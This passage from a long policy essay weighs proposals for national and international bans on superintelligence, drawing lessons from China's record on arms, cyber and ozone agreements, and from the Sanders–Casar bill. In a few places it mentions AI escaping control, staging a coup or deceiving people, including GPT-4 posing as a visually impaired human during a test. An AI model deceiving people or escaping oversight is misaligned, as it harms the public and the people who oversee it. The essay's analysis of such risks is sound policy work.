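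Beijing denies the test, the American broadcaster WTOP reports. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025, published almost five years after the alleged test, did not mention it, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* had criticised an earlier edition for accusing other countries on little evidence. The US government may have intelligence it cannot publish, but outsiders have no good reason to treat the charge as proven. An accusation that a country had trained a forbidden AI system could easily be denied and remain unproven too.

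China's refusal to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal is much clearer. It has publicly rejected talks on a three-way treaty with the United States and Russia, according to AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026). In 2025 independent analysts estimated that China had about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700.

Chris McGuire, Mallaby's guest on the podcast, worked on nuclear arms control before helping to run technology policy in the Biden White House. He says Beijing regards arms control as a tool America used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. That was one reason his colleagues restricted chip sales to China instead of proposing joint management of AI. McGuire has an interest in defending that policy. Mallaby told him that the academics and company leaders he had just met in China were far more open to discussing AI safety. McGuire also recalled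 that American officials had quietly cooperated with the Russians on devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

China has fewer nuclear warheads than America and still refuses limits, since a freeze would preserve America's lead. This also counts against the suspicion that China favours limits only when it is behind. It might object for the same reason to an AI agreement that froze each country at its current level. A ceiling below the level both have reached would be more attractive to China, because the leading country would have to give up more.

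### Cyber-espionage and the South China Sea

In September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. China had a reason to agree, because the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking the year before and was preparing sanctions.

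The number of known Chinese intrusions fell, but FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and thought changes within the Chinese military had contributed. In November 2018 an official at America's National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries, and linked them to the Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges.

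The threat of sanctions probably led Beijing to show some restraint for a while. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from satisfying Washington. The agreement's wording also made violations hard to prove, because a stolen jet engine design can help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer. Campaigners who want to ban some uses of AI and permit others would face this problem constantly.

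China was more open in rejecting the South China Sea ruling. In July 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, an international tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. China had ratified the convention under which the tribunal sat, but it refused to take part and declared the ruling null and void. It argued that in 2006 it had opted out of compulsory arbitration on maritime boundaries, but the tribunal held that this exception did not apply. The ruling is legally binding, but nobody has the power to enforce it, and Chinese ships still patrol the disputed waters.

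Other great powers have also rejected international rulings, as the United States did with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua. Relying on a court to settle AI treaty disputes with China or the United States would therefore be unwise. A treaty that let each side respond directly to the other's violations would depend less on China accepting an outsider's verdict.

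### How scientists caught the CFC-11 producers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer. Governments report how much they produce, and rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. China, the largest producer, has received more from the fund than any other country. It had to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010.

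In May 2018 a team led by scientists at an American government agency reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013, although countries reported making almost none of the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought chemicals from Chinese foam suppliers, had them tested and found CFC-11.

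Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, recounts the EIA's explanation of why Chinese foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11. Stricter building standards raised demand for better foam just as China was phasing out the gas that had replaced CFC-11, and the replacement became expensive. The industry consisted of many small firms, and officials were not looking for a chemical they thought had disappeared.

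In China's first public response, at a meeting in July 2018, its delegates denounced the EIA's "baseless accusations" but accepted that the scientific paper deserved attention. By November they were admitting that China's system for monitoring such gases was extremely weak.

Other scientists were meanwhile working out where the gas came from, using measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, a Japanese island. Winds from China sometimes carried air with unusually high levels of CFC-11 to the two stations. The scientists used weather records and computer models to calculate which emissions would best explain those peaks. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. The increase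 came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives China's account of its crackdown. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in 2018 and 656 in 2019. They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $33,000 each, and destroyed three hidden factories. Police arrested several suspects, and the industry offered informants up to 500,000 yuan, more than twice the average fine.

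In these raids, inspectors found about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the three factories, and enough raw material to make roughly 220 tonnes more. Together, that is less than 4% of the extra CFC-11 that eastern China was releasing each year. A factory's stock on one day is not its annual output, but either the inspectors missed most of the producers or most had stopped production before the raids.

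Emissions from eastern China still fell, to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. That was less than before the illegal production began and about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average. Worldwide emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019. Stephen Montzka, who led the team that first noticed the problem, said the Montreal Protocol seemed to have passed "a major test", according to CIRES, the American research institute where he is a fellow.

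The other members never formally blamed or penalised China, but Japan had warned that it might be hard to keep supporting the fund at the same level if recipient countries were still producing CFC-11. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* also reported that a review of the affair could lead to financial penalties. Publicity, the prospect of losing money and some arrests were apparently enough to curb production.

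Campaigners can fairly cite this case as evidence that China will correct a violation once foreigners expose it. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond if Beijing itself had ordered the violation, because these producers were small firms breaking Chinese law and the government lost almost nothing by stopping them. Since 2022 scientists have also detected unexpected emissions of another gas, HFC-23, and Yang reports that suspicion has again fallen on China.

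### Whether AI training leaves anything similar

CFC-11 emissions were unusually easy to detect. The gas has no significant natural source, so an unexplained rise had to come from human activity. It stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years and drifts across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure it without Beijing's permission. They could also compare their readings with decades of earlier measurements.

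Training an AI model releases nothing so distinctive. It uses electricity and produces heat, but so does every other job in a data centre. Satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment, but not which program is running inside.

A training run's size makes it easier to detect from a distance, but only above a certain point. An H100 chip might average 40% of its top speed, so a thousand of them would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. With cooling, they would need around 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. To reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, a developer would need a million such chips and more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing a project that large. A lower limit rules out a larger number of dangerous systems but is much harder to monitor from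 a distance, which is why MIRI wants to keep track of the chips themselves.

The CFC-11 investigation was also slow. Scientists reported the rise in emissions about five years after it began, and took another year to trace it to eastern China. The ozone layer could withstand the delay, though the foam made in the meantime may hold more than 100,000 tonnes of the gas, which will leak out over the coming decades. In an AI race that a few months' lead could decide, detection this slow would come too late.

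### The conditions under which agreements held

Countries kept these agreements most reliably when what they gave up had little military value, when others could detect cheating, and when cheaters faced consequences.

| Agreement | Military value of what members gave up | Could outsiders see violations? | Cost of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | High, but the five recognised powers kept their weapons | Often, because nuclear material leaves traces | Sanctions and even air strikes, for weaker countries |
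| Biological Weapons Convention | Low to Washington, high to Moscow | Rarely | Very little for the Soviet Union |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Low for countries with nuclear weapons | Large stocks yes, small ones no | Sanctions and expelled diplomats |
| Montreal Protocol | Almost none | Yes, by measuring the air | Bad publicity and a threat to funding |
| A ban on superintelligence | Possibly higher than for any earlier weapon | Very large data centres yes, small projects and new methods hardly at all | For China, loss of foreign chips. For the United States, nothing obvious |

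Arms control can work even for weapons with significant military value. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Good inspections can therefore offset much of the military incentive to cheat. But the treaty was a partial cut of the kind that Aschenbrenner considers stable, not a ban on a decisive weapon.

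If Tegmark is right that nobody could control superintelligence, a ban would meet the first condition as easily as the Montreal Protocol does, provided that governments believed him. They might not all agree, just as the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about whether biological weapons were worth having.

The ozone agreement also succeeded because industry had other gases to use, and it came under strain when one of them became expensive. Under a ban on superintelligence, the substitute would be tool AI. Companies and armies would have little reason to cheat if it could do most of what they wanted, but if it fell far short, they would face the same temptation as the foam makers, with much more money at stake.

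The red line against chatbots that pose as humans comes much closer to meeting all three conditions. Such chatbots have some use in propaganda but are unlikely to decide a war, and the rule is easy to check and enforce. A ban on superintelligence would need inspections at least as intrusive as those for missiles, and a penalty that both countries feared. Washington could threaten to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, at least until China can make its own. China has no comparable way to limit American computing power, so its main threat would be to resume developing superintelligence itself.

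## Banning superintelligence at home before China agrees

Treaties take years to negotiate, and some campaigners want Western governments to ban superintelligence at home in the meantime. ControlAI makes the case most clearly. Leahy and Alfour write that it is good for a country to ban superintelligence unilaterally, but they oppose giving up data centres, chips or existing AI systems unless rivals do the same. A domestic ban doesn't depend on whether China would sign a treaty or cheat on it, but supporters still have to answer the objection that restraint at home hands China the lead.

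### The case for going first

Leahy and Alfour argue that nobody could control a superintelligence, so one built in America would threaten the American government as well as its enemies. They call it an "enemy from within" that could stage a coup. British lawmakers who moved to ban superintelligence in 2026 made the same argument. One of them, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described it as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

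If they are right, a country that bans superintelligence is not disarming itself. But as with Tegmark's argument, a ban by one country alone makes sense only if a second country racing to build superintelligence would add enough to the risk of catastrophe.

A system that escaped human control would endanger its home country first only in the sense that its earliest damage might be to the company that built it or to the local power grid. The extinction that ControlAI fears would be worldwide, so a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would be as dangerous to people in Ohio as one that escaped in California. An American ban would protect Americans mainly by stopping the laboratories that are likely to build superintelligence first.

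How much protection a domestic ban gives depends on how far behind foreign developers are. If Chinese laboratories trail by seven months and keep up their pace, an American halt postpones the danger by about seven months, which is the same lead that critics fear losing. That is little time to work out how to control a superintelligence or negotiate a treaty.

Leahy and Alfour pair a domestic ban with an international one, and do not claim that the domestic ban would be enough. They point to Alibaba's ambitions and say the only known way to prevent extinction is for nobody anywhere to build superintelligence.

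### Whether an American halt would slow China

Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. Leahy and Alfour complain that American developers publish key techniques, release software that anyone can copy, and train employees who later leave for Chinese firms. They also say Chinese companies have used public access to American models to make versions "nearly as strong" through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model because it was so good at breaking into computer systems, but unauthorised people got access to it. Leahy and Alfour repeat a rumour that it leaked to China.

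They use this list to argue that unregulated companies harm American security. Other supporters of a ban can also argue that if America stopped, China would have less to copy. If half of China's progress comes from following American work, its laboratories would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap after an American halt. Once they caught up, they might slow down further because they would have no more American advances to copy.

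DeepSeek's record suggests that Chinese laboratories can follow American ones without leaked methods. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. Knowing that such a model was possible may have helped DeepSeek more than a leaked method would have, and America cannot take back the knowledge its earlier releases have already given competitors.

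A ban would also put skilled people out of work. Leahy and Alfour note that several former employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already returned to China to join or found AI companies. More might follow if American laboratories had to stop their most ambitious research.

Washington could also cut off much of the flow of AI knowledge to China without halting American development, by making AI companies keep secrets as defence contractors do. Leahy and Alfour observe that the government would never let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35 fighter. The argument that China copies American work therefore supports tighter security at least as well as it supports a ban. But secrecy would not reduce the danger from AI development in America, and it would make it harder for America to show China that it was holding back.

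### Whether a ban at home makes a treaty more likely

A government invites accusations of hypocrisy if it asks others to give up superintelligence while its own companies build it. Passing a domestic ban first would answer that charge. A law is also better evidence of intent than a speech, and the next president could not undo it without Congress.

Going first has helped persuade rivals to negotiate arms treaties, but it has not reliably led them to comply. In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. China refused to join and continued atmospheric testing until 1980. An earlier informal pause had ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off the largest nuclear explosion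 in history. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, which helped produce a treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants an American ban, cites a different precedent. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he says Ronald Reagan was smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty. But Reagan kept his missiles until he had a deal. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, and he traded them away in the 1987 treaty. That precedent fits ControlAI's approach to chips and data centres better than it fits a ban that asks for nothing in return.

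A unilateral American ban would have opposite effects depending on Chinese leaders' motives, which Washington does not know. If they want America to stop because they are behind, the ban gives them what they want without requiring anything in return. If they fear superintelligence themselves, it removes their best reason for building it, which is that the Americans will build it anyway.

### The argument over data centres

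In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site of more than 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. A 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 H100 chips and complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly three weeks.

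ControlAI opposes such a halt partly because it would not stop superintelligence. Companies would keep their existing data centres, and better methods would let those run increasingly capable models. Developers could also build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates. As a sign that some developers care little where they build, Leahy and Alfour cite a New Yorker report about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In the company's early days, he reportedly suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war.

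Critics also object that a halt would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The strength of this objection depends on whether the halt covers only superintelligence or also its precursors, which ControlAI defines as the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing it. Precursors are useful in their own right. Armies have used them in Ukraine and in the American conflict with Iran, biologists use AlphaFold, and programmers use AI for most software tasks. A country that gave them up on its own would be weaker, and its rivals would have no reason to follow. ControlAI would therefore limit precursors only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

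The charge of disarmament is less fair to Sanders's bill than to a plain ban on construction, because the bill would also forbid exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. China could no longer buy American chips under licence, but it would keep its own chips, its power stations and everything it had already bought, so America would still give up more. Allies such as Britain and Japan would also be cut off until they passed similar laws.

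Under the bill, the moratorium would end only after Congress provided for federal approval of AI products, protected workers from losing their jobs, and made sure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Affected communities would also need the power to refuse data centres. Congress could meet these conditions without banning superintelligence, and a Chinese ban on superintelligence would not end the American moratorium.

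The China objection appears even in the bill's findings, which cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to show that industry leaders favour a pause. Hassabis had said he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei made his support for slowing down conditional on other countries doing the same.

Conservative critics put the point more crudely, as in a Townhall (2026) column about the bill, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also sponsored: "Do you really think China will wait on the U.S. government?" ControlAI would agree that China would not wait, but it draws the opposite conclusion about whether to ban superintelligence.

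### From a moratorium to a ban

Sanders has since moved closer to ControlAI's position. On 3 September he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Three weeks later he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the ban as a bill.

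The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and safety rules. ControlAI's distinction would separate these two measures. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which would include GPT-4. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to correct a safety fault.

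In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar add that the United States would pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but the domestic pause would not wait for those agreements. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk. That is a reasonable argument for regulation, but it does not address what the United States should do if China continues developing superintelligence.

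On 4 November, the day after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day 1". She had helped introduce the bill in the House. Americans also voted on 47 local measures about data centres this year, and Sanders says only one that favoured building them passed, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*. Those votes are weak evidence of support for a ban, because much of the opposition was to electricity prices, noise and other local effects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

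Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump would almost certainly veto it. He told the UN in September that America would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using the word for AI in general, however. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override the veto.

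### Where a law could draw the line

ControlAI's distinction is clear for data centres and AlphaFold, neither of which is a superintelligence. It is less clear for the next generation of large models, which might be valuable tools or might be the superintelligence the law forbids. When Leahy and Alfour discuss precursors, they consider computing power and the AI systems already in circulation, but they don't say whether the law would forbid a larger successor to Claude Mythos.

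A law could define superintelligence by what it can do. The Sanders–Casar summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas the definition that Common Dreams quotes covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said could qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's wording would probably forbid a product that companies were about to start using, while the wording in Common Dreams might not.

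A worse problem with any definition of this kind is that nobody can test a system's abilities until it exists. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but if ControlAI is right that nobody could control one, officials might be unable to destroy it.

The law would have to work mainly by deterring people from trying. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and offending companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and several companies have said publicly that they are building superintelligence. A cautious lawyer would tell them to stay well within the law, so it would also restrain ordinary frontier models, to a degree that depends on how worried each company was about breaking it.

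Congress could instead try to ban the warning signs of superintelligence. The bill prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". ControlAI uses "precursor" for equipment, but here it refers to abilities. They include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. Deception is already common. In 2023 OpenAI reported that during a test GPT-4 had told a worker hired online that it was a person with poor eyesight. A strict reading of the bill would ban many current models, while a loose one would leave officials to decide which deceptions counted.

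Listing features also encourages companies to design around them. The 1994 US assault weapons ban named some guns by model and identified others by features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling very similar guns.

That leaves limits on training, which are easier to enforce because developers can calculate how many operations a training run will use before it begins. But no one knows what the right limit is. The Sanders–Casar pause starts at 10²⁵ operations, while a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI as anything trained with more than 10²⁶, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket.

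Suppose officials believe that superintelligence lies somewhere within the next five tenfold increases in training computation, and think every part of that range equally likely. If they will accept a 10% chance of reaching it, they can allow half of one tenfold increase, which means training runs about three times larger than today's. If they will accept only a 1% chance, they can allow runs about 12% larger. And if methods improve by a factor of 2.5 a year, as in the study of image recognition that Aguirre cites, better methods alone would have the same effect as that 12% increase in less than seven weeks.

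So a law meant to address the danger seriously would have to limit at least one precursor, the training of larger models, and before long the research that makes training more efficient. Companies could still build data centres, run existing models for customers and sell them to the armed forces. ControlAI's distinction is still a reason to prefer limits on training to limits on building data centres, but it does not show that a country can ban superintelligence alone without giving up something of military value.

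Limits on training are also preferable because they are easier to undo. A government that learned of a Chinese breakthrough could lift a ban on large training runs in a day, and its companies would still have their chips and engineers. After a long moratorium on data centre construction, the companies would need a year or more to build the missing data centres.

### How much of the lead a ban would use up

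Trump says America leads China in AI "by a lot". In early 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, estimated the lead at seven months. That was the average time Chinese models had taken since 2023 to match the best American one, with a range of four to 14 months. The index compares released models, so it misses any that companies in either country keep private. Chinese developers may also prepare their models for well-known tests, which would make the real gap larger.

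The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that safety rules would use up very little of this lead. He put the cost of the American safety bills then under discussion at about 1%. The likely next round, which would add outside audits and checks on where chips are, might cost another 1%, though he admitted he did not know the details. Some of his readers thought this estimate was much too low, because tracking chips would change how companies sell them and run data centres.

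If Alexander's figures are about right, the delay is only a few days. The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that loses 1% of its computing power falls less than three days behind, and one that loses 2% falls about five days behind. Alexander also noticed that some people who oppose safety rules for fear of China are happy for NVIDIA to sell chips there, which could shrink America's lead far more than the rules would.

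Hawks can accept all this and still oppose a ban, because it would stop progress rather than just slow it, as a safety rule does. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes this position (ITIF 2026). It favours safety research and testing alongside the development of more capable systems, but says the Sanders–Casar bill would give Beijing an advantage, since China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". Alexander's argument does not contradict this, because he was defending modest rules and said that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one.

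The table shows how much of a seven-month lead each kind of rule would use up if Chinese companies kept their present pace.

| American rule | Delay to American developers | Share of the lead used |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules costing 1–2% of computing power | 3–5 days | About 1–2% |
| A six-month pause on larger models | Six months | Most of it |
| A pause until a new department has written its rules | Probably more than a year | All of it |
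| A moratorium on new data centres | Little at first, more each year | Hard to estimate |
| A ban on superintelligence alone | None until developers approach the line | None at first, then all of it within seven months |

The estimate for the new department may be optimistic. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The agency opened a year later and did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. If the new department moved at that speed, Chinese companies would catch up long before the American pause ended, even if they advanced at half their present rate.

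A ban on superintelligence alone looks much less burdensome, because American companies could keep improving their models until they came near the forbidden level. But they would then have to stop, and Chinese developers would reach the same level within months. Washington would have to choose between repealing its law and letting them move ahead. By then it would need either an agreement with Beijing or enough evidence of danger to persuade Beijing to stop as well.

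People who share ControlAI's view of the danger would not see losing the lead as a drawback, since they think being first to superintelligence is worth nothing. ITIF calls many of the worst risks speculative and expects the leading country to gain a great deal, so the two sides could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the ban.

### What Britain and the EU could do

Few of the most capable models come from Britain or the EU, so a ban there would stop little on its own. Britain matters more than the EU because Google DeepMind is based in London. A British ban could forbid DeepMind's staff to work on superintelligence, even if the training took place in American data centres. Parliament could also apply the law to British citizens abroad, as it does with bribery. But Google could move the work to California, where the law would not reach the many researchers who are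 not British.

The EU has more influence over what companies sell. Its AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk", and it requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk. A ban on selling superintelligence in Europe would go further, but a company that had built a superintelligence could still use it for its own research without selling it.

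Europe's strongest leverage comes from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The Netherlands already restricts what ASML sells to China. In theory, it could also block sales to factories that make chips for any country without a ban on superintelligence, including the United States, but no European government has shown any wish to confront Washington in this way.

ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons. A country with no leading laboratory gives up little by passing one, so Beijing would learn little from it about American intentions. But that country would gain experience in legally defining superintelligence and applying the definition to real companies, and American lawmakers would need the same experience.

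## Agreements that bind each side only when the other is bound

If a government limits AI at home, its rival may not do the same. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word.

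Some campaigners answer by proposing reciprocal agreements, in which each side restrains itself only as much and as long as the other does. This is a way for each country to avoid its worst result in the two-player game described earlier, which was to refrain while the other raced.

### ControlAI's conditional agreement

ControlAI proposes to limit precursors through a conditional agreement, whose duties begin after a stated set of countries has joined. Leahy and Alfour want to wait for "a critical mass" of members, so that no country has to take a "leap of faith". They do not say how large it should be or which countries it must include. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, use "conditional" differently. In their proposed treaty, the condition is that AI has become unacceptably risky, not that enough countries have joined.

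Earlier treaties have also set conditions on who must join before they take effect. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after 11 ratifications, from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the gases it controlled, and it did so on schedule in 1989. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty instead requires ratification by all 44 countries it lists. Several have not ratified it, including the United States and China, so 30 years later the treaty is still not in force.

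For AI, a threshold is hard to choose because one country has most of the computing power. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States holds 80% of the world's total before any deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If a treaty took effect once its members held 85%, the United States could reach the threshold without China by joining with countries that hold another 5%, and the limits would then apply to American companies but not to Chinese ones. A 95% threshold would require China to join, because the rest of the world holds only 92%, but it would also let either the United States or China block the treaty by staying out.

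A country can also demand concessions if a treaty cannot take effect without it. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. China could similarly ask for advanced chips in return for joining an AI treaty.

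If a treaty takes effect only once both the United States and China have joined, and its limits begin on the same day in both countries, neither has to restrain itself first. But if China secretly resumed large training runs six months later, American companies would be the only ones restrained, just as if Congress had acted without a treaty, until somebody noticed. The treaty also wouldn't limit anyone while countries were still joining, and companies would have good reason to finish their largest projects in that time.

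If Beijing expected Washington to refuse such a treaty, China's signature would be weak evidence that it was willing to be bound, because it could win credit abroad for a promise that would probably never take effect.

### Penalties for outsiders and cheats

Leahy and Alfour want escalating consequences. Countries that build data centres above a certain level might face export controls. Those that automate too much of their economy, or put general-purpose AI into military command and control, might face sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes. Finally, Leahy and Alfour claim "a legitimate right to self-defense" against countries that pursue superintelligence.

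They do not distinguish between members that cheat and countries that never joined. A treaty normally creates no duties for a country that has not agreed to it, but members can refuse to trade with outsiders. Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of ozone-depleting gases from non-members. South Korea, a big exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992 partly because of the trade rules.

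China would be much harder to pressure. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and the two governments agreed a truce later that year. An embargo on China would also have little effect without American support, and if the United States stayed out of the agreement, it is hard to see who would embargo it.

The claim to self-defence goes beyond most readings of international law. The UN Charter recognises the right when "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, with the United States voting in favour. ControlAI could reply that nobody would get a chance to respond once superintelligence existed. But an attack on a Chinese data centre would risk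 nuclear war, so the threat is most credible against small countries, although MIRI's draft treaty also provides for action against countries that have not joined.

### *A Narrow Path* and Chinese regulators

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), by ControlAI's founder, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computation and negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, set out a longer programme. Phase 0 would stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It would also bar companies from building AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can escape their environment, and require licences for models above a certain size. Phase 1 would set up international institutions to keep these measures from collapsing under rivalry between states.

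The 2024 plan asked countries to adopt the Phase 0 measures immediately. Those measures included licensing large models, which restricts a precursor, so Leahy and Alfour's insistence on waiting for other countries looks like a change of position. Waiting makes the charge of unilateral disarmament easier to answer, but the restrictions would start later.

Phase 0 depends on national regulators who are independent of politicians and can shut down training runs, prosecute individuals, and even dissolve companies and auction their assets. A red-teaming exercise, in which a critic looks for ways a plan could fail, found this assumption unrealistic given China's political economy. Central officials, local officials and favoured companies can pressure a Chinese regulator, and the two main bodies that enforce AI rules do so selectively, in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities.

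One of the critic's examples is Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. Regulators halted its stock-market listing in 2020, two days before trading was due to start. The episode raises doubts about the regulators' independence, but it also shows how quickly the Chinese state can stop a national champion. The treaty would be in more danger if leaders in Beijing wanted a company to continue banned work.

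Local officials may protect a company even when Beijing wants the rules enforced, because they earn promotion through growth and investment. During the clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Much of the illegal CFC-11 came from around the same two provinces. A province might similarly protect an AI company it regards as its champion, as Anhui regards the speech-recognition company iFlytek. China could then break a treaty without its leaders having decided to, and Washington would struggle to tell whether the violation was deliberate.

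Companies could also cheat on their own. A laboratory might train several models, each just below the licensing threshold, and merge them into a much more capable one after they had passed inspection. This could happen anywhere, but the critic expected weaker internal resistance to such cheating in Chinese companies, where oversight committees have little power over managers.

The critic proposed asking for competence, transparency and outside supervision instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry. There, IAEA inspectors work alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, both part of Party-led ministries. An AI agency could do the same, and could describe its work in the provinces as training and technical support, which Beijing would accept more easily than an accusation that its local officials cheat. The nuclear example shows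 that China can work with foreign inspectors, at least at civilian sites.

China would also need reasons to stay in an agreement. The critic suggested access to foreign markets and advanced chips, senior roles in joint research, exclusive use of the best safety-tested models, and a share of the profits from AGI. Chips are probably the most attractive today, but once Chinese factories can match them, they will be worth less to Beijing and China will be more tempted to leave. The critic still thought a treaty with China was possible, and suspected that the United States might be the bigger obstacle.

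### The AI Futures Project's verified slowdown

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project starts with just two countries and assumes that neither trusts the other. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the deal should benefit each side even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat.

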